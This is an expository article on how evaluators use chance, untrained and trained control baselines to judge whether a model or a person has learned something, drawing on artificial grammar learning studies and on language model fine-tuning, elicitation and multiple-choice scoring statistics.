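# Baselines for showing that a model has learned: chance, untrained and trained controls

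## What counts as evidence that a model has learned something

A baseline is a score that an evaluator compares with a model's own score to judge how much of the model's score came from training. A test score alone is weak evidence of learning. A model that answers 60% of exam questions correctly may have learned the subject in its latest round of training. It may also have known most of the answers before, or have only become better at giving its choice in the format the grading program expects. If each question has two options, random guessing would score about 50%. Hamrick and Sachs (2017), in *Establishing Evidence of Learning in Experiments Employing Artificial Linguistic Systems*, list the comparisons that researchers on human language learning use to distinguish these cases: chance, untrained controls and trained controls. The same comparisons can be used for language models.

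### Models, training and scores

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its abilities depend on its weights, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers start from random weights and adjust them until the network predicts a very large body of text well. The result is the base model. Fine-tuning is any further training of that model, either on examples of the output developers want or by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones.

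In-context learning does not change a model's weights. According to *Nested Learning* (2025), the term originally meant a language model's ability to use knowledge from pretraining to work out and perform a new task from its context alone, for instance from a few solved examples in the prompt. The paper itself uses the term more broadly, for any adaptation to a given context. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows, however, that running a transformer block (the basic unit of most language models) with examples in its context is mathematically equivalent to running it without them on slightly altered weights. So an evaluator who puts five solved examples in one model's prompt and none in another's has, in effect, changed one of the models before comparing them.

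A score is the number that comes out of a test under one particular prompt and one particular way of grading. A capability is supposed to be something steadier. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines it as a measurable behaviour for which the average score over many questions *q* and many prompts *p*,

E[*m*(*q*, *p*)] ≥ τ,

stays significantly above a baseline τ and survives small changes of wording. So a baseline already sits inside the definition, and whoever chooses τ has a large say in which capabilities a model turns out to have. The definition concerns what a model does and is silent on how it came to do it. A model can have a capability to which the training under study contributed nothing.

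Human performance is a common baseline. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, recommends human baselines for deciding whether a score of, say, 10% is strong or poor. This comparison is useful, but it doesn't show what produced the score.

### The missing score

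A claim of learning is a causal claim. If fine-tuning on chemistry taught a model chemistry, then the same system, trained in the same way but without the chemistry, would have scored lower. What the evaluator wants is the difference

effect = *Y*(with the ingredient) − *Y*(without the ingredient),

where *Y* is the score that the system would get under each condition. Statisticians call the two values potential outcomes. Any actual system either had the ingredient or did not, so one of the two values is always missing, and no single training run can supply the difference. This is the "fundamental problem of causal inference", and a baseline is an observed score that stands in for the missing one.

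Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, study a narrow kind of learning, the memorisation of individual passages. They estimate how well a model would have predicted a passage from its training text had it never trained on that passage. Comparing the model before and after it trains on the passage is not enough, because a model in the middle of pretraining also gets better at predicting text it has never seen. They therefore also track passages that the developers held out of training. If the log-probability of the trained passages rises by 5 over some stretch of training, and that of the held-out passages rises by 3, they attribute the difference of 2 to memorisation. This method assumes that the trained passages would have improved at the same rate as the held-out ones if the model had not trained on them, and nobody can check this assumption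 directly.

Lesci and colleagues also criticize two other ways of estimating the missing score, and both have counterparts in capability testing. Some researchers train many models with and without a passage and average the results, which describes the architecture in general rather than the particular model being studied. A control run in a fine-tuning experiment has the same limitation, because it is a separate run with its own random variation. Other researchers assume the missing score is negligible. In capability testing, this would mean reporting a score of 60% and crediting all of it to training.

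### Chance, untrained controls and trained controls

The chance baseline is the score expected from guessing on the same test, along with the spread of scores that guessing produces. If a model scores clearly above this baseline, its answers are related to the correct ones in some way. That relation may come from knowledge of the subject or from a quirk in how the wrong options were written.

An untrained control is a model with the same architecture as the trained one but without the training whose effect is in question. The evaluator gives both models the same questions and prompt and grades them with the same program. A difference between their scores shows that training changed something, but not which part of training was responsible, because training on any subject also gives a model practice with the question format and makes many changes to its weights.

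A trained control is a model trained with the same amount of data, format and settings, but without the ingredient said to cause the learning. Its score comes closest to the missing score in the equation above. A good trained control is hard to build because anything taken out of the dataset, such as the chemistry, has to be replaced, and the replacement may have effects of its own.

Which model counts as the untrained control depends on the claim being tested. For a claim about pretraining, the control is the same network with random weights, while for a claim about fine-tuning it is the base model, which has been pretrained but not fine-tuned. If an evaluator compares a fine-tuned model with a randomly initialized network and attributes the difference to fine-tuning, the result is misleading because that difference also includes the effects of pretraining.

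| Baseline | Claim: pretraining produced the ability | Claim: fine-tuning produced the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Guessing on the same test | Guessing on the same test |
| Untrained control | Same network, random weights | The base model |
| Trained control | Same network, pretrained on as much text without the relevant material | Base model, fine-tuned the same way on data without the relevant material |

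### One score, several conclusions

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on several thousand pharmacology questions with four options each. The fine-tuned model then scores 60% on 400 new questions of the same kind. Because this is far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing, the developer concludes that fine-tuning taught the model pharmacology.

If the base model scores 25% on the same test, fine-tuning added 35 points and the conclusion looks plausible, but it is not yet safe. A base model that knows a good deal of pharmacology will also score 25% if an unclear prompt leads it to answer "A" every time and the right answers are spread evenly across the four letters. If the base model scores 45%, much of the performance was there beforehand and fine-tuning added 15 points. If it scores 58%, the difference is two points, or eight questions out of 400, which is too small to distinguish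 from noise. In all these cases the fine-tuned model scores 60%, which is 35 points above chance.

Suppose the developer also fine-tunes a second copy of the base model, with the same settings, on an equal number of four-option questions about medieval history, and this copy scores 57% on the pharmacology test. The pharmacology in the training data then accounts for about three points, whatever the base model scored. If the base model scored 25%, 32 of the 35 points gained also appeared after training that contained no pharmacology. If it scored 45%, 12 of the 15 points did, and if it scored 58%, there was hardly any gain to explain. In the 25% case, the most likely explanation is that the base model had most of the knowledge from pretraining, and that either set of questions got it used to reading four options and naming one. Both sets may also share some clue, such as a tendency for the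 longest option to be right, which both copies learned to follow. If the base model had scored 25% and the history copy 26%, practice with the format would explain almost none of the gain, and the developer's case would be much stronger.

*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies models that handle images and text together, and measures acquisition as a model's highest score at any point in fine-tuning minus its score before fine-tuning. On held-out data, even training on names alone, with no direct supervision on attributes, briefly raised the score for one semantic capability from about 13.9 to peaks of roughly 15.6 to 17.7. In another comparison, the pretrained model scored 29.9 on this capability, the model trained on names alone scored 32.2, and the model given the fullest form of structured supervision scored 44.6. Of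 the 14.7 points gained over the pretrained model, 2.3 came with names alone. A reader who had only the pretrained model for comparison would have credited all 14.7 to the structure.

The highest of many noisy scores taken during training will tend to be above a single earlier score even if the model learned nothing, so the fair comparison for a peak score is the peak score of a control run. However, using the peak score catches abilities that appear during training and later fade, which a test of the finished model would miss.

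### A higher score, an elicited ability, a new ability

Even with a good trained control, it can be unclear whether fine-tuning taught the model an ability or elicited one it already had. If only the pharmacology data raised the score, the data may have taught the model pharmacology or brought out pharmacology it already knew. Saying that the score rose only compares two measurements. Saying that fine-tuning elicited the ability adds that the base model had it but did not show it, while saying that the model acquired the ability adds that the base model lacked it. Evaluators often write as if they had evidence for acquisition when they have evidence only that the score rose.

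Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that elicitation and teaching can both raise accuracy from the same zero-shot score (the score without any examples in the prompt). A base model's score of 25% therefore doesn't prove that the ability is absent. The difference matters in practice because people with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a dangerous ability that is latent, whereas they would need to supply more information to teach a model one it lacks.

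Researchers disagree about when a model already has an ability and when training gives it one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls an ability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Donoway and colleagues allow that fine-tuning can also elicit an ability the model already has. If no prompt gets a base model above 25%, but it answers well after fine-tuning on twenty examples, then by the rule in *The Master Key Hypothesis* it lacked the ability before fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues' view allows that it may already have had it. Their view seems better here, since twenty examples can hardly contain a subject like pharmacology.

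*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with a finite budget of attempts and search. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours within this set more likely, and creates one if it enlarges the set. "Practically" matters because a language model gives a tiny probability to almost any string of text. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts will usually fail a single try, but it has an 87% chance of at least one success in a hundred independent tries.

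Their account also explains how elicitation can produce very large gains. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to the base model. The ideal result of such training gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

*p*₀(*y*) · exp(*R*(*y*)/β),

where *p*₀ is the base model's probability and *R* the reward. Let right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, with β at 0.2. The odds of a right answer then grow by a factor of about 148, and a base rate of 2% becomes 75%. The score has risen by 73 points, and every right answer the model now gives was already within its reach. The weak spot of the definition is its dependence on the budget, which Li and Liu acknowledge. An answer that turns up once in a million attempts is within reach for one laboratory and out of reach for another.

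The effort put into prompting matters for the same reason. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that poor elicitation can make evaluators miss a model's abilities, and that elicitation that overfits to the test can also mislead them. If an evaluator spends a week tuning prompts for the fine-tuned model and an afternoon on the base model, part of the measured gain will come from the difference in prompting.

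Instead of searching the base model for a hidden ability, an evaluator can estimate how much information fine-tuning had to supply. Donoway and colleagues add up, over the *n* training examples, how much worse the model predicted each answer when it first met it than the finished model predicts new answers:

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − *L*_test).

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the *i*-th answer in bits, and *L*_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. A pure guess among four options has a loss of 2 bits. Suppose the finished model averages 0.5 bits. If the loss drops to that level after 20 examples, the total is about 30 bits; if it drops after 5,000, the total is about 7,500. A small total suggests elicitation but does not prove it, because a single example can sometimes show which of many possible rules is right. Learning the answer format also produces a quick early improvement, which Donoway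 and colleagues distinguish from acquiring a capability.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the room for new information by training only a few of a model's weights. Training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. At 16 bits each, a hundred weights hold 200 bytes, about as much as a couple of sentences of plain text. Recovery reached half only in the best cases, and the result may not carry over to facts that were never in the pretraining data. For the tasks in the study, though, 200 bytes seems unlikely to have been enough to hold the skill itself, so most of the gain from training 100 or fewer weights was probably elicitation.

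## Control groups in human learning experiments

Psychologists have used all three baselines on people and have argued about them for decades. Much of the argument concerns artificial grammar learning, an experiment that dates back to Arthur Reber in 1967. Participants spend a few minutes memorising strings of letters such as KXZQ and XHZQHZ. The strings come from a hidden grammar, a diagram of points joined by lettered arrows, where each path from the start to an exit spells a permitted string. The experimenter reveals that the strings followed rules only after participants have memorised them. Participants then see new strings, half of them grammatical, and judge whether each one follows the rules. They typically get more than 50% right but can say little about how they did it.

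The advantage over guessing is often only a few percentage points, so a small error in the baseline can create or hide the whole effect. Many of these experiments also test people only once, after training, so there is no earlier score for comparison. Hamrick and Sachs point out that in such designs, some strings may look more regular than others even to untrained people, and participants may make up their own rules or pick up knowledge from the test itself. Any of these can produce answers that agree with the grammar even if participants learned nothing from training. A chance baseline doesn't account for these problems. Untrained controls are subject to them too, but not necessarily to the same degree as the trained group. Trained controls who have memorised meaningless strings may also find rules in those strings.

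### Why untrained people depart from 50%

Dulany, Carlson and Dewey ran the first untrained control group in 1984. Its participants classified 56% of the test strings correctly without having seen any training strings. In *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, Redington and Chater (1996) discuss two possible reasons. The grammatical strings may have looked right from the outset, or, as Dulany suspected, participants may have recognized familiar items such as MTV, which happened to be grammatical.

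The other possible reason is that participants learned during the test. In the standard set of test strings, all 25 grammatical strings begin with V or M, and so do 17 of the 25 ungrammatical ones. A participant who notices that nearly everything begins with V or M may start to reject the eight exceptions. Rejecting those eight and guessing on the other 42 would average 29 correct out of 50, or 58%. In data that Redington and Chater had collected earlier, six of the eight exceptions were among the ten ungrammatical strings that untrained participants found easiest to classify.

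Reber and Perruchet (2003), in *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning*, argue against the idea that untrained people learn during the test. (This is Rolf Reber, not the Arthur Reber of 1967.) They collected the scores of 16 untrained groups, three of them their own. If people learned during the test, they reason, these groups should average above 50%, but the mean was only 50.38%, with a range of 45% to 60% and a standard deviation of 4.23 points.

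This argument assumes that learning during the test always helps. But participants aren't told which answers are right, so they can only learn what is typical of the test. Redington and Chater had already pointed out that the typical strings may be the ungrammatical ones, in which case learning pushes the score below 50%. If such learning helped in some experiments and hurt in others, we would expect a mean close to 50%. The spread of the scores also needs explaining. In Reber and Perruchet's own untrained groups, which had 13, 17 and 26 members, individual differences alone would make a group's score vary by a standard deviation of only 1.4 to 2 points. If the other groups were of similar size, something systematic pushed scores up in some studies and down in others, possibly pre-existing bias or learning during the test.

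In *Learning on the fly*, Rohrmeier used simulations to see whether learning during the test could have such effects. Simple computer models judged whether each string was more familiar than the strings before it, then trained on that string without feedback. On Dulany and colleagues' strings, a model that stored only single letters and pairs of letters scored 76%. On the strings from an experiment by Meulemans and Van der Linden, it scored 41%, compared with 45% for the untrained people in that experiment. Whether the model scored above or below chance depended on whether the letter groups most common in the whole test occurred more often in the grammatical or the ungrammatical strings. With learning switched off, the model scored 50% on every set.

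Simulations can only show that learning of this kind is possible. Rohrmeier also reports an experiment with melodies in which untrained listeners started at 50% correct and rose to about 62% during the test. An existing bias would have affected their score from the first melody. *Incidental and online learning of melodic structure* (Rohrmeier, Rebuschat and Cross, 2011), the published account of that experiment, reports a large effect of learning during the test in the trained group too. The mean of 50.38% therefore rules out, at most, a general tendency of untrained people to improve, but not learning during the test in a particular study. In Reber and Perruchet's own experiments, though, bias is probably the better explanation, because common letter groups were almost equally frequent in their grammatical and ungrammatical strings.

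Untrained people's scores also depend on what they believe about the task. Redington and Chater worry that participants who have seen no training strings have little reason to try. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Perceptual Categorization and Recognition Memory*, Palmeri and Flanery (1999) gave untrained students a reason by telling them, falsely, that dot patterns from one category had flashed on a screen too briefly for conscious perception. The students then sorted new patterns into members and non-members of the category with 60.4% accuracy. Knowlton and Squire had earlier asked untrained people only to imagine that they had seen patterns, and those people performed at chance. The cover story may well explain the ten-point difference between the two groups.

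### Four groups and one test

To find out what untrained people base their judgements on, Reber and Perruchet had 30 French students memorise 20 grammatical strings for five minutes and gave another 30 no training. All 60 then judged 40 test strings. The untrained students' answers were far from random, as they tended to reject strings with many different letters and, above all, strings in which the same letter appeared twice in a row. The dislike of doubled letters is odd because people usually take repetition as a sign of order. Reber and Perruchet suggest that the students, who had heard that the task was not easy, thought a doubled letter too obvious to be the answer. A property that sways answers but is irrelevant to what participants were supposed to learn is called a non-specific feature. The students who had memorised grammatical strings showed no reliable dislike of doubled letters.

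The experiment used two versions of the strings with identical structure, one spelled with consonants that are common in French and the other with rarer ones. The trained students scored 56.2% with the common letters and 55.6% with the rare ones, while the untrained students scored 51.3% and 44.6%. Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one gives 4.9 points of learning with common letters and 11 points with rare letters. The groups were small and the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant, but nearly all of it came from the untrained students' scores.

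In a second experiment, Reber and Perruchet gave the rare-letter test to 91 other students in four groups. One group memorised grammatical strings, one memorised random strings of the same five letters, and one had no training. The fourth, which they call the pseudo-random group, memorised the grammatical strings with the letters of each one shuffled, so that string lengths and letter frequencies stayed the same. The last column of the table gives the weight of doubled letters in a regression of the students' "yes" answers on features of the strings. A large negative number means students tended to reject strings with doubled letters.

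| Group | Students | Correct | Weight of doubled letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26 | 48.8% | −0.82 |
| Random strings | 24 | 59.2% | −0.47 |
| Pseudo-random strings | 21 | 53.9% | 0.03 |
| Grammatical strings | 20 | 55.3% | 0.08 |

Whether the results show that the students learned the grammar depends on which control group is the baseline. The grammar group scored 6.5 points higher than the untrained group, a statistically significant difference, so an experimenter who had run only these two groups would have reported learning. The grammar group scored 1.4 points higher than the pseudo-random group and 3.9 points lower than the random group. Neither difference was significant, so an experimenter who had used either of these trained controls as the baseline would have reported no evidence of learning.

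Chance is the worst baseline here. Judging by the standard deviations Reber and Perruchet give, all three groups that memorised something scored further above 50% than random variation would readily explain. By that standard, the students who memorised random letters would count as having learned the grammar, and better than those who memorised grammatical strings. Reber and Perruchet suggest that memorising random strings raised the students' accuracy by narrowing their guesses about which features might matter. One of the random group's training strings also appeared in the test, but excluding it did not substantially change the results.

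Although the trained control removed the evidence for learning, the grammar group may still have learned something. With about 20 students in each group, its 1.4-point lead over the pseudo-random group has a margin of error of roughly five points either way. The data are therefore compatible with a true advantage of six points, about as large as the lead over the untrained group.

### What subtraction assumes

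In their later reply to critics, Perruchet and Reber (2003), in *Why untrained control groups provide invalid baselines*, write the usual calculation as

*L* = *E* − *C*,

where *L* is learning, *E* the score of the experimental (trained) group and *C* the score of the control group. To see what the formula takes for granted, split each score into parts. On a test with a chance score of 50%, let *b* be the number of points that non-specific features add to or take from the untrained group's score, *b*′ the number they add to or take from the trained group's score, and *g* the points that come from knowing the grammar. Then

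*C* = 50 + *b*,

*E* = 50 + *g* + *b*′,

*E* − *C* = *g* + (*b*′ − *b*).

The subtraction gives *g* only if *b*′ equals *b*, that is, if training adds knowledge without changing the strength of the old biases. Reber and Perruchet's experiments contradict this additivity assumption, because untrained students strongly disliked doubled letters while those who had memorised grammatical strings showed no such dislike.

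If training removes the bias altogether, *b*′ is zero and the subtraction gives *g* − *b*, which can understate or overstate learning. If the bias happens to favour the grammatical strings, untrained people might score 60%. Trained people who lose the bias but learn some of the grammar might also score 60%, so the difference is zero despite ten points of real learning. If the bias instead works against the grammatical strings, untrained people might score 40%. Trained people who lose the bias and learn nothing about the grammar would score 50%, so the difference is ten points even though no learning took place.

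Perruchet and Reber show with an invented grammar how easily this can happen. The grammar permits any three-letter string whose middle letter is T or L. Untrained people know nothing of this rule and reject every string with a doubled letter. Trained people have stopped doing so but, for the sake of the example, have learned nothing about the middle letter either, so they guess. Here are three tests that an experimenter might give them:

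| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical strings | VTX, SLX, RTT, VLL, TTS | VTX, SLT, RTX, VLL, TTS | VTX, SLX, RTT, TLL, VTS |
| Ungrammatical strings | VXX, SSX, RMT, VXL, TVS | VXX, SST, RMX, VXL, TVS | VXX, SSX, RMT, TXL, VVS |
| Untrained score | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Trained score | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Apparent learning | +10 points | 0 | −10 points |

In Test A, untrained people correctly accept the grammatical strings VTX and SLX but wrongly reject RTT, VLL and TTS. Among the ungrammatical strings, they correctly reject VXX and SSX but wrongly accept the other three, so they score 40%. Test B swaps T and X in a few places where neither letter matters to the grammar, so that two strings in each half contain a doubled letter, and the score becomes 50%. Test C swaps T and V instead, which leaves more doubled letters among the ungrammatical strings, and the score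 becomes 60%. The people have not changed, and every test looks fair because each grammatical string has an ungrammatical partner that differs from it only in the middle letter. Yet an experimenter who used untrained people as the control would conclude from Test A that training worked, from Test B that it did nothing and from Test C that it did harm.

Real tests are often unbalanced in this way. In the experiment by Meulemans and Van der Linden mentioned above, the trained group scored 53.55% and the untrained group 45.10%. More than half of that 8.45-point difference comes from the untrained group scoring below 50%. Reber and Perruchet predicted the scores of 11 untrained groups from earlier studies, using only the biases they had measured in their own students and the features of the test strings. The predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.74. But Rohrmeier found a similar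 correlation, 0.71, in a partly overlapping set of studies, between untrained people's scores and the letter-group statistics that drive learning during the test. So the correlation of 0.74 is good evidence that the test strings were unbalanced, but weaker evidence that people had the bias before the test.

### Learning as the replacement of biases

Dienes and Altmann (2003), in *Measuring learning using an untrained control group*, accept nearly all of the data but reject the conclusion. They agree that the additivity assumption is usually false. In their view, learning generally replaces one set of biases with another, and existing models of grammar learning already work this way. But they deny that the subtraction depends on additivity. Someone who has learned holds knowledge that agrees better with the experimenter's grammar than what they held before, so the trained group should score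 higher than the untrained one whether the new knowledge adds to the old biases or replaces them. A theory of learning that predicts this difference therefore gains support when the difference appears.

This argument shows that learning should produce a difference, but experimenters need to infer learning from a difference, and Test A is a counterexample to that inference. Dienes and Altmann answer cases of this sort by considering people whose biases before training run against the grammar and who rise from below 50% to exactly 50% after it. These people have not acquired anything that agrees with the grammar, but their new habits disagree with it less than their old ones did, and one could call that a form of learning. When people swap one useful bias for an equally useful one, their overall score stays the same although their answers to particular strings change. *Are Human Learners Capable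 of Learning Arbitrary Language Structures*, a later experiment with an untrained control as its reference group, looks for such changes, since training may help with one category of items and hurt with another, leaving the average unchanged.

Perruchet and Reber accept the definition of learning but deny that losing the dislike of doubled letters satisfies it. The definition requires agreement with the grammar, and the invented grammar has nothing to do with doubling. Across all possible strings, doubled letters are as frequent in trigrams with T or L in the middle as in random trigrams, at two for every 26 strings. Any link between doubling and grammaticality in Tests A and C therefore comes from which ten strings the experimenter happened to pick. Losing the dislike counts as learning on one test and as the opposite of learning on another, so it cannot be knowledge of the grammar.

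Reber and Perruchet have the stronger argument on this point. A difference between a trained and an untrained group that is too large to be luck shows that training changed how people answer, but unless the test strings are balanced, it doesn't show that they learned any of the grammar, let alone how much. However, Dienes and Altmann are right that only an untrained group can reveal which biases people start with, and therefore which of them training replaced. Reber and Perruchet's own argument against untrained controls depends on using an untrained group in this way.

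The two sides also disagree about how to repair the method. Dienes and Altmann would keep the untrained group and use regression to measure which features of the strings influence each group. Perruchet and Reber object that this works only for features the experimenter has thought of. They prefer a control group that memorises material as close as possible to the grammatical strings. Its remaining biases should then resemble those of the experimental group, which makes the additivity assumption more nearly true. They add that this group should score close to 50%, as a sign that the test is balanced. Dienes and Altmann ask why, in that case, one shouldn't skip the control and compare the trained group with 50%. Perruchet and Reber reply that the control is needed to check whether the test is balanced. They concede that a score of 50% can also come from biases that cancel out. They also concede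 that the crossover design, in which two groups train on different grammars and serve as each other's controls, is more elegant but takes more work.

Their requirement is hard to meet. The random and pseudo-random groups in their own experiment scored 59.2% and 53.9%, so on a strict reading the experiment can't show whether participants learned the grammar. They soften the rule in a footnote, where they say that a control score away from 50% may still serve as a baseline if the control and experimental groups trained under very similar conditions. The pseudo-random group comes closest to meeting that condition.

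The right choice between their two trained controls depends on what counts as grammar. Only the pseudo-random strings preserve how often each letter occurs. If letter frequencies are part of what the experimenter wants people to learn, the pseudo-random group has already been taught some of the material and is too strict a control. Dienes and Altmann insist that only a theory of learning can settle such questions, and Reber and Perruchet also call the design of control material a theoretical task. The two pairs disagree about whether a control group must receive some form of training whatever the theory.

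Untrained controls remained in use after the dispute. Antoniou, Ettlinger and Wong (2016), in *Complexity, Training Paradigm Design, and the Contribution of Memory Subsystems*, taught people an invented language and compared them with a group that only took the test. On each question, both groups chose between two spoken words and then heard whether they were right. The trained group scored 61.2% and the test-only group 43.4%, where guessing would give 50%. If training also removed whatever held the test-only group below chance, up to 6.6 points of the 17.8-point difference do not reflect knowledge of the language. Antoniou and colleagues also relate scores to memory. In the trained group, people with better procedural memory (the kind that supports skills and habits) did better on the simpler of the two rules, and people with better memory for facts did better on the more complex one. The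 test-only group showed neither pattern, which makes it less likely that the trained group's success came from test-taking strategies.

### What carries over to models

Because an experimenter cannot copy a person, the trained and untrained groups have to be different people, and individual differences make the comparison less precise. Testing the same people before and after training does not easily solve this, since the first test can teach them something. With a network, an evaluator can train one exact copy, keep another as the control, and start each question with the same weights and an empty context. This removes individual differences and prevents learning from one question to the next, except in systems that keep a memory or update their weights during the test. Rohrmeier's simulations with learning switched off were controls of this kind, which an experimenter could not run on people.

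The additivity assumption can still fail when the trained and control models start as exact copies, because training can remove a model's biases. Suppose a base model answers "A" to every four-option question, and "A" is correct 15% of the time, so the model scores 15%. If fine-tuning only breaks this habit and the model now guesses evenly among the options, its score rises to 25% without any new knowledge of the subject. On a test where "A" is correct 35% of the time, the same fine-tuning lowers the score by ten points. Tests A and C showed the same effect, with a dislike of doubled letters instead of a preference for one option. The problem is easier to fix here than in psychology, because an evaluator can give a model the same questions many times with the options in a different order, whereas a student would remember them.

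Untrained participants resemble a base model more than a network with random weights. They can read, they recognise familiar letter strings such as MTV, and they have ideas about what experimenters want. A base model also has habits from pretraining, and its score may reflect those habits as much as any lack of knowledge.

Reber and Perruchet's advice to make the control's training as similar as possible applies to models with little change, but it is also hard to decide what to leave out of a model's training. An evaluator who fine-tunes one control on random text and another on shuffled versions of the real training data may get two different baseline scores, as Reber and Perruchet did. The evaluator should choose between those controls based on the claim being tested, and it is safer to choose before seeing the scores.

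## What guessing would score

An evaluator can calculate the chance baseline without training a second model. In the grammar experiments it was 50%, because half of the test strings were grammatical. Language model tests come in more formats and allow more ways of guessing.

### The average guess

If a question has *m* options and a guesser picks each with equal probability, the guess is right with probability *p* = 1/*m*. That is 50% for two options and 25% for four. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, prove that this holds even if some options are right more often than others. Let *q*ⱼ be the share of questions whose right answer is option *j*. The guesser picks option *j* with probability 1/*m* whatever the question, so the expected score is

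Σⱼ *q*ⱼ · (1/*m*) = 1/*m*,

because the shares add up to 1.

A guesser who knows which answer is most often right can beat uniform guessing by always giving that answer, a strategy called majority-class guessing. If "yes" is the right answer to 70 of 100 yes/no questions, this strategy scores 70%, which is 20 points above uniform guessing. A model that has learned nothing in fine-tuning except that "yes" is usually right will get the same score. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) therefore reports both uniform chance and a second baseline that picks the option most often correct in the training data, without reading the question.

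A model may also give answers in proportions that match neither kind of guessing. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025), a study of models that recognise emotions in speech, adds a baseline for this case. If a model gives answer *j* in a share *r*ⱼ of its responses, a guesser that answers in the same proportions would score Σⱼ *r*ⱼ*q*ⱼ on average. On the yes/no test above, a model that says "yes" 90% of the time has a baseline of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. A base model that always answers "A" scores exactly its baseline on every test, as it should, because its answers don't depend on the questions. This baseline is especially useful before and after fine-tuning, which may change how often the model gives each answer.

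When questions have different numbers of options, chance is the average of 1/*m* over the questions, where *m* is the number of options for each question. On a test with 50 two-option and 50 five-option questions, it is 35%. Dividing 1 by the average number of options, 3.5, gives about 29%, which is too low. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) calculates chance by averaging 1/*m* over questions. Two small models, Mathstral and a version of LLaMA, scored 21.94% and 31.01% on its multiple-choice questions, and neither was significantly above chance.

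Some formats have no single chance score. In *CyberSOCEval* (2025), each malware question has nine options, and a model must tick all the right options and no others. A guesser who picks at random how many options to tick, and then which ones, gets about 0.63% of the questions right. A guesser who always ticks one option gets 4.3%, because 39% of the questions have exactly one right option. The higher figure is the safer baseline, since a model could easily end up routinely ticking just one option.

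### How far luck can go

These figures are averages, and an actual guesser will land above or below them. If a guesser answers *n* questions independently, each with probability *p* of being right, the probability of exactly *k* right answers follows the binomial distribution:

P(*X* = *k*) = C(*n*, *k*) · *p*ᵏ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of *n*. The standard deviation of the number right is √(*np*(1 − *p*)).

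On 100 four-option questions, a guesser averages 25 right with a standard deviation of 4.3. Adding up the formula from *k* = 33 to 100 shows that guessers get 33 or more right about 4.5% of the time, and they get 36 or more right about 0.9% of the time. By the usual 5% convention, a model needs at least 33% on such a test before luck becomes an unlikely explanation, and a score of 30% is weak evidence that the model did better than guessing. The threshold falls to about 29% for 400 questions and about 27% for 1,000. If the questions have different numbers of options, the Poisson binomial distribution generalises the formula by giving each question its own *p*.

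Schumann and Riezler (2025), in *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA*, ask whether a model does better than guessing on a single question. They sample many answers and compute the probability that the model's true success rate is above 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of options, treating all success rates as equally likely beforehand. With five options and 32 samples, 6 right answers give a probability of about 50%, and 10 give about 95%. For two Llama 3 models on a set of algebra questions, this probability closely tracked how often at least one of the 32 samples contained sound reasoning, as judged by another language model.

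### Rescaled scores

A score of 60% is more impressive with four options than with two. To compare such scores, evaluators often rescale accuracy *a* to

(*a* − *p*)/(1 − *p*),

which is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect score. With four options 60% becomes 47%, and with two it becomes 20%. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies the formula to each question separately because its questions differ in their number of options. A right answer earns 1 whatever the number. A wrong answer earns −1 on a two-option question and −0.25 on a five-option one, so that uniform guessing averages zero on both.

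The rescaled score is the share of questions the model can answer correctly without guessing, provided it guesses uniformly among all the options on the rest. If that share is *s*, the model's accuracy is *a* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*p*, and solving for *s* gives the formula. The assumption fails when the model can rule out only some of the wrong options. For example, a model that rules out two wrong options out of four on every question, and guesses between the other two, scores 50%. The formula turns this into 33%, although the model guesses on every question.

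Models don't spread their wrong answers evenly either. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight answers to each question from two Qwen3 models, with their reasoning mode on and off. On hard four-option science questions, two wrong answers to the same question matched between 61% and 77% of the time. They would match a third of the time if they were spread evenly over the three wrong options. The formula still works on average if the answers a model favours are right a quarter of the time on questions it hasn't learned to answer. But if the question writers chose wrong options that attract people with partial knowledge, the model will do worse than guessing on those questions, and the rescaled score will understate what it has learned.

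*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the rescaling leaves uncorrected. Models answered the same 670 atmospheric science problems twice, once with four options and once without them, when they had to write a program to compute the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with options, or 92.7% after rescaling, but it computed only 61.9% of the answers to within 20% of the correct value. Across six models the gap after rescaling was 20 to 39 points, and still 12 to 27 points after Ran and colleagues removed problems with faulty answer keys. Models often computed a wrong value and then picked the nearest option. For the weaker models, some of the gap may reflect trouble with writing programs, but the stronger ones did about equally well with and without code on a related set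 of problems.

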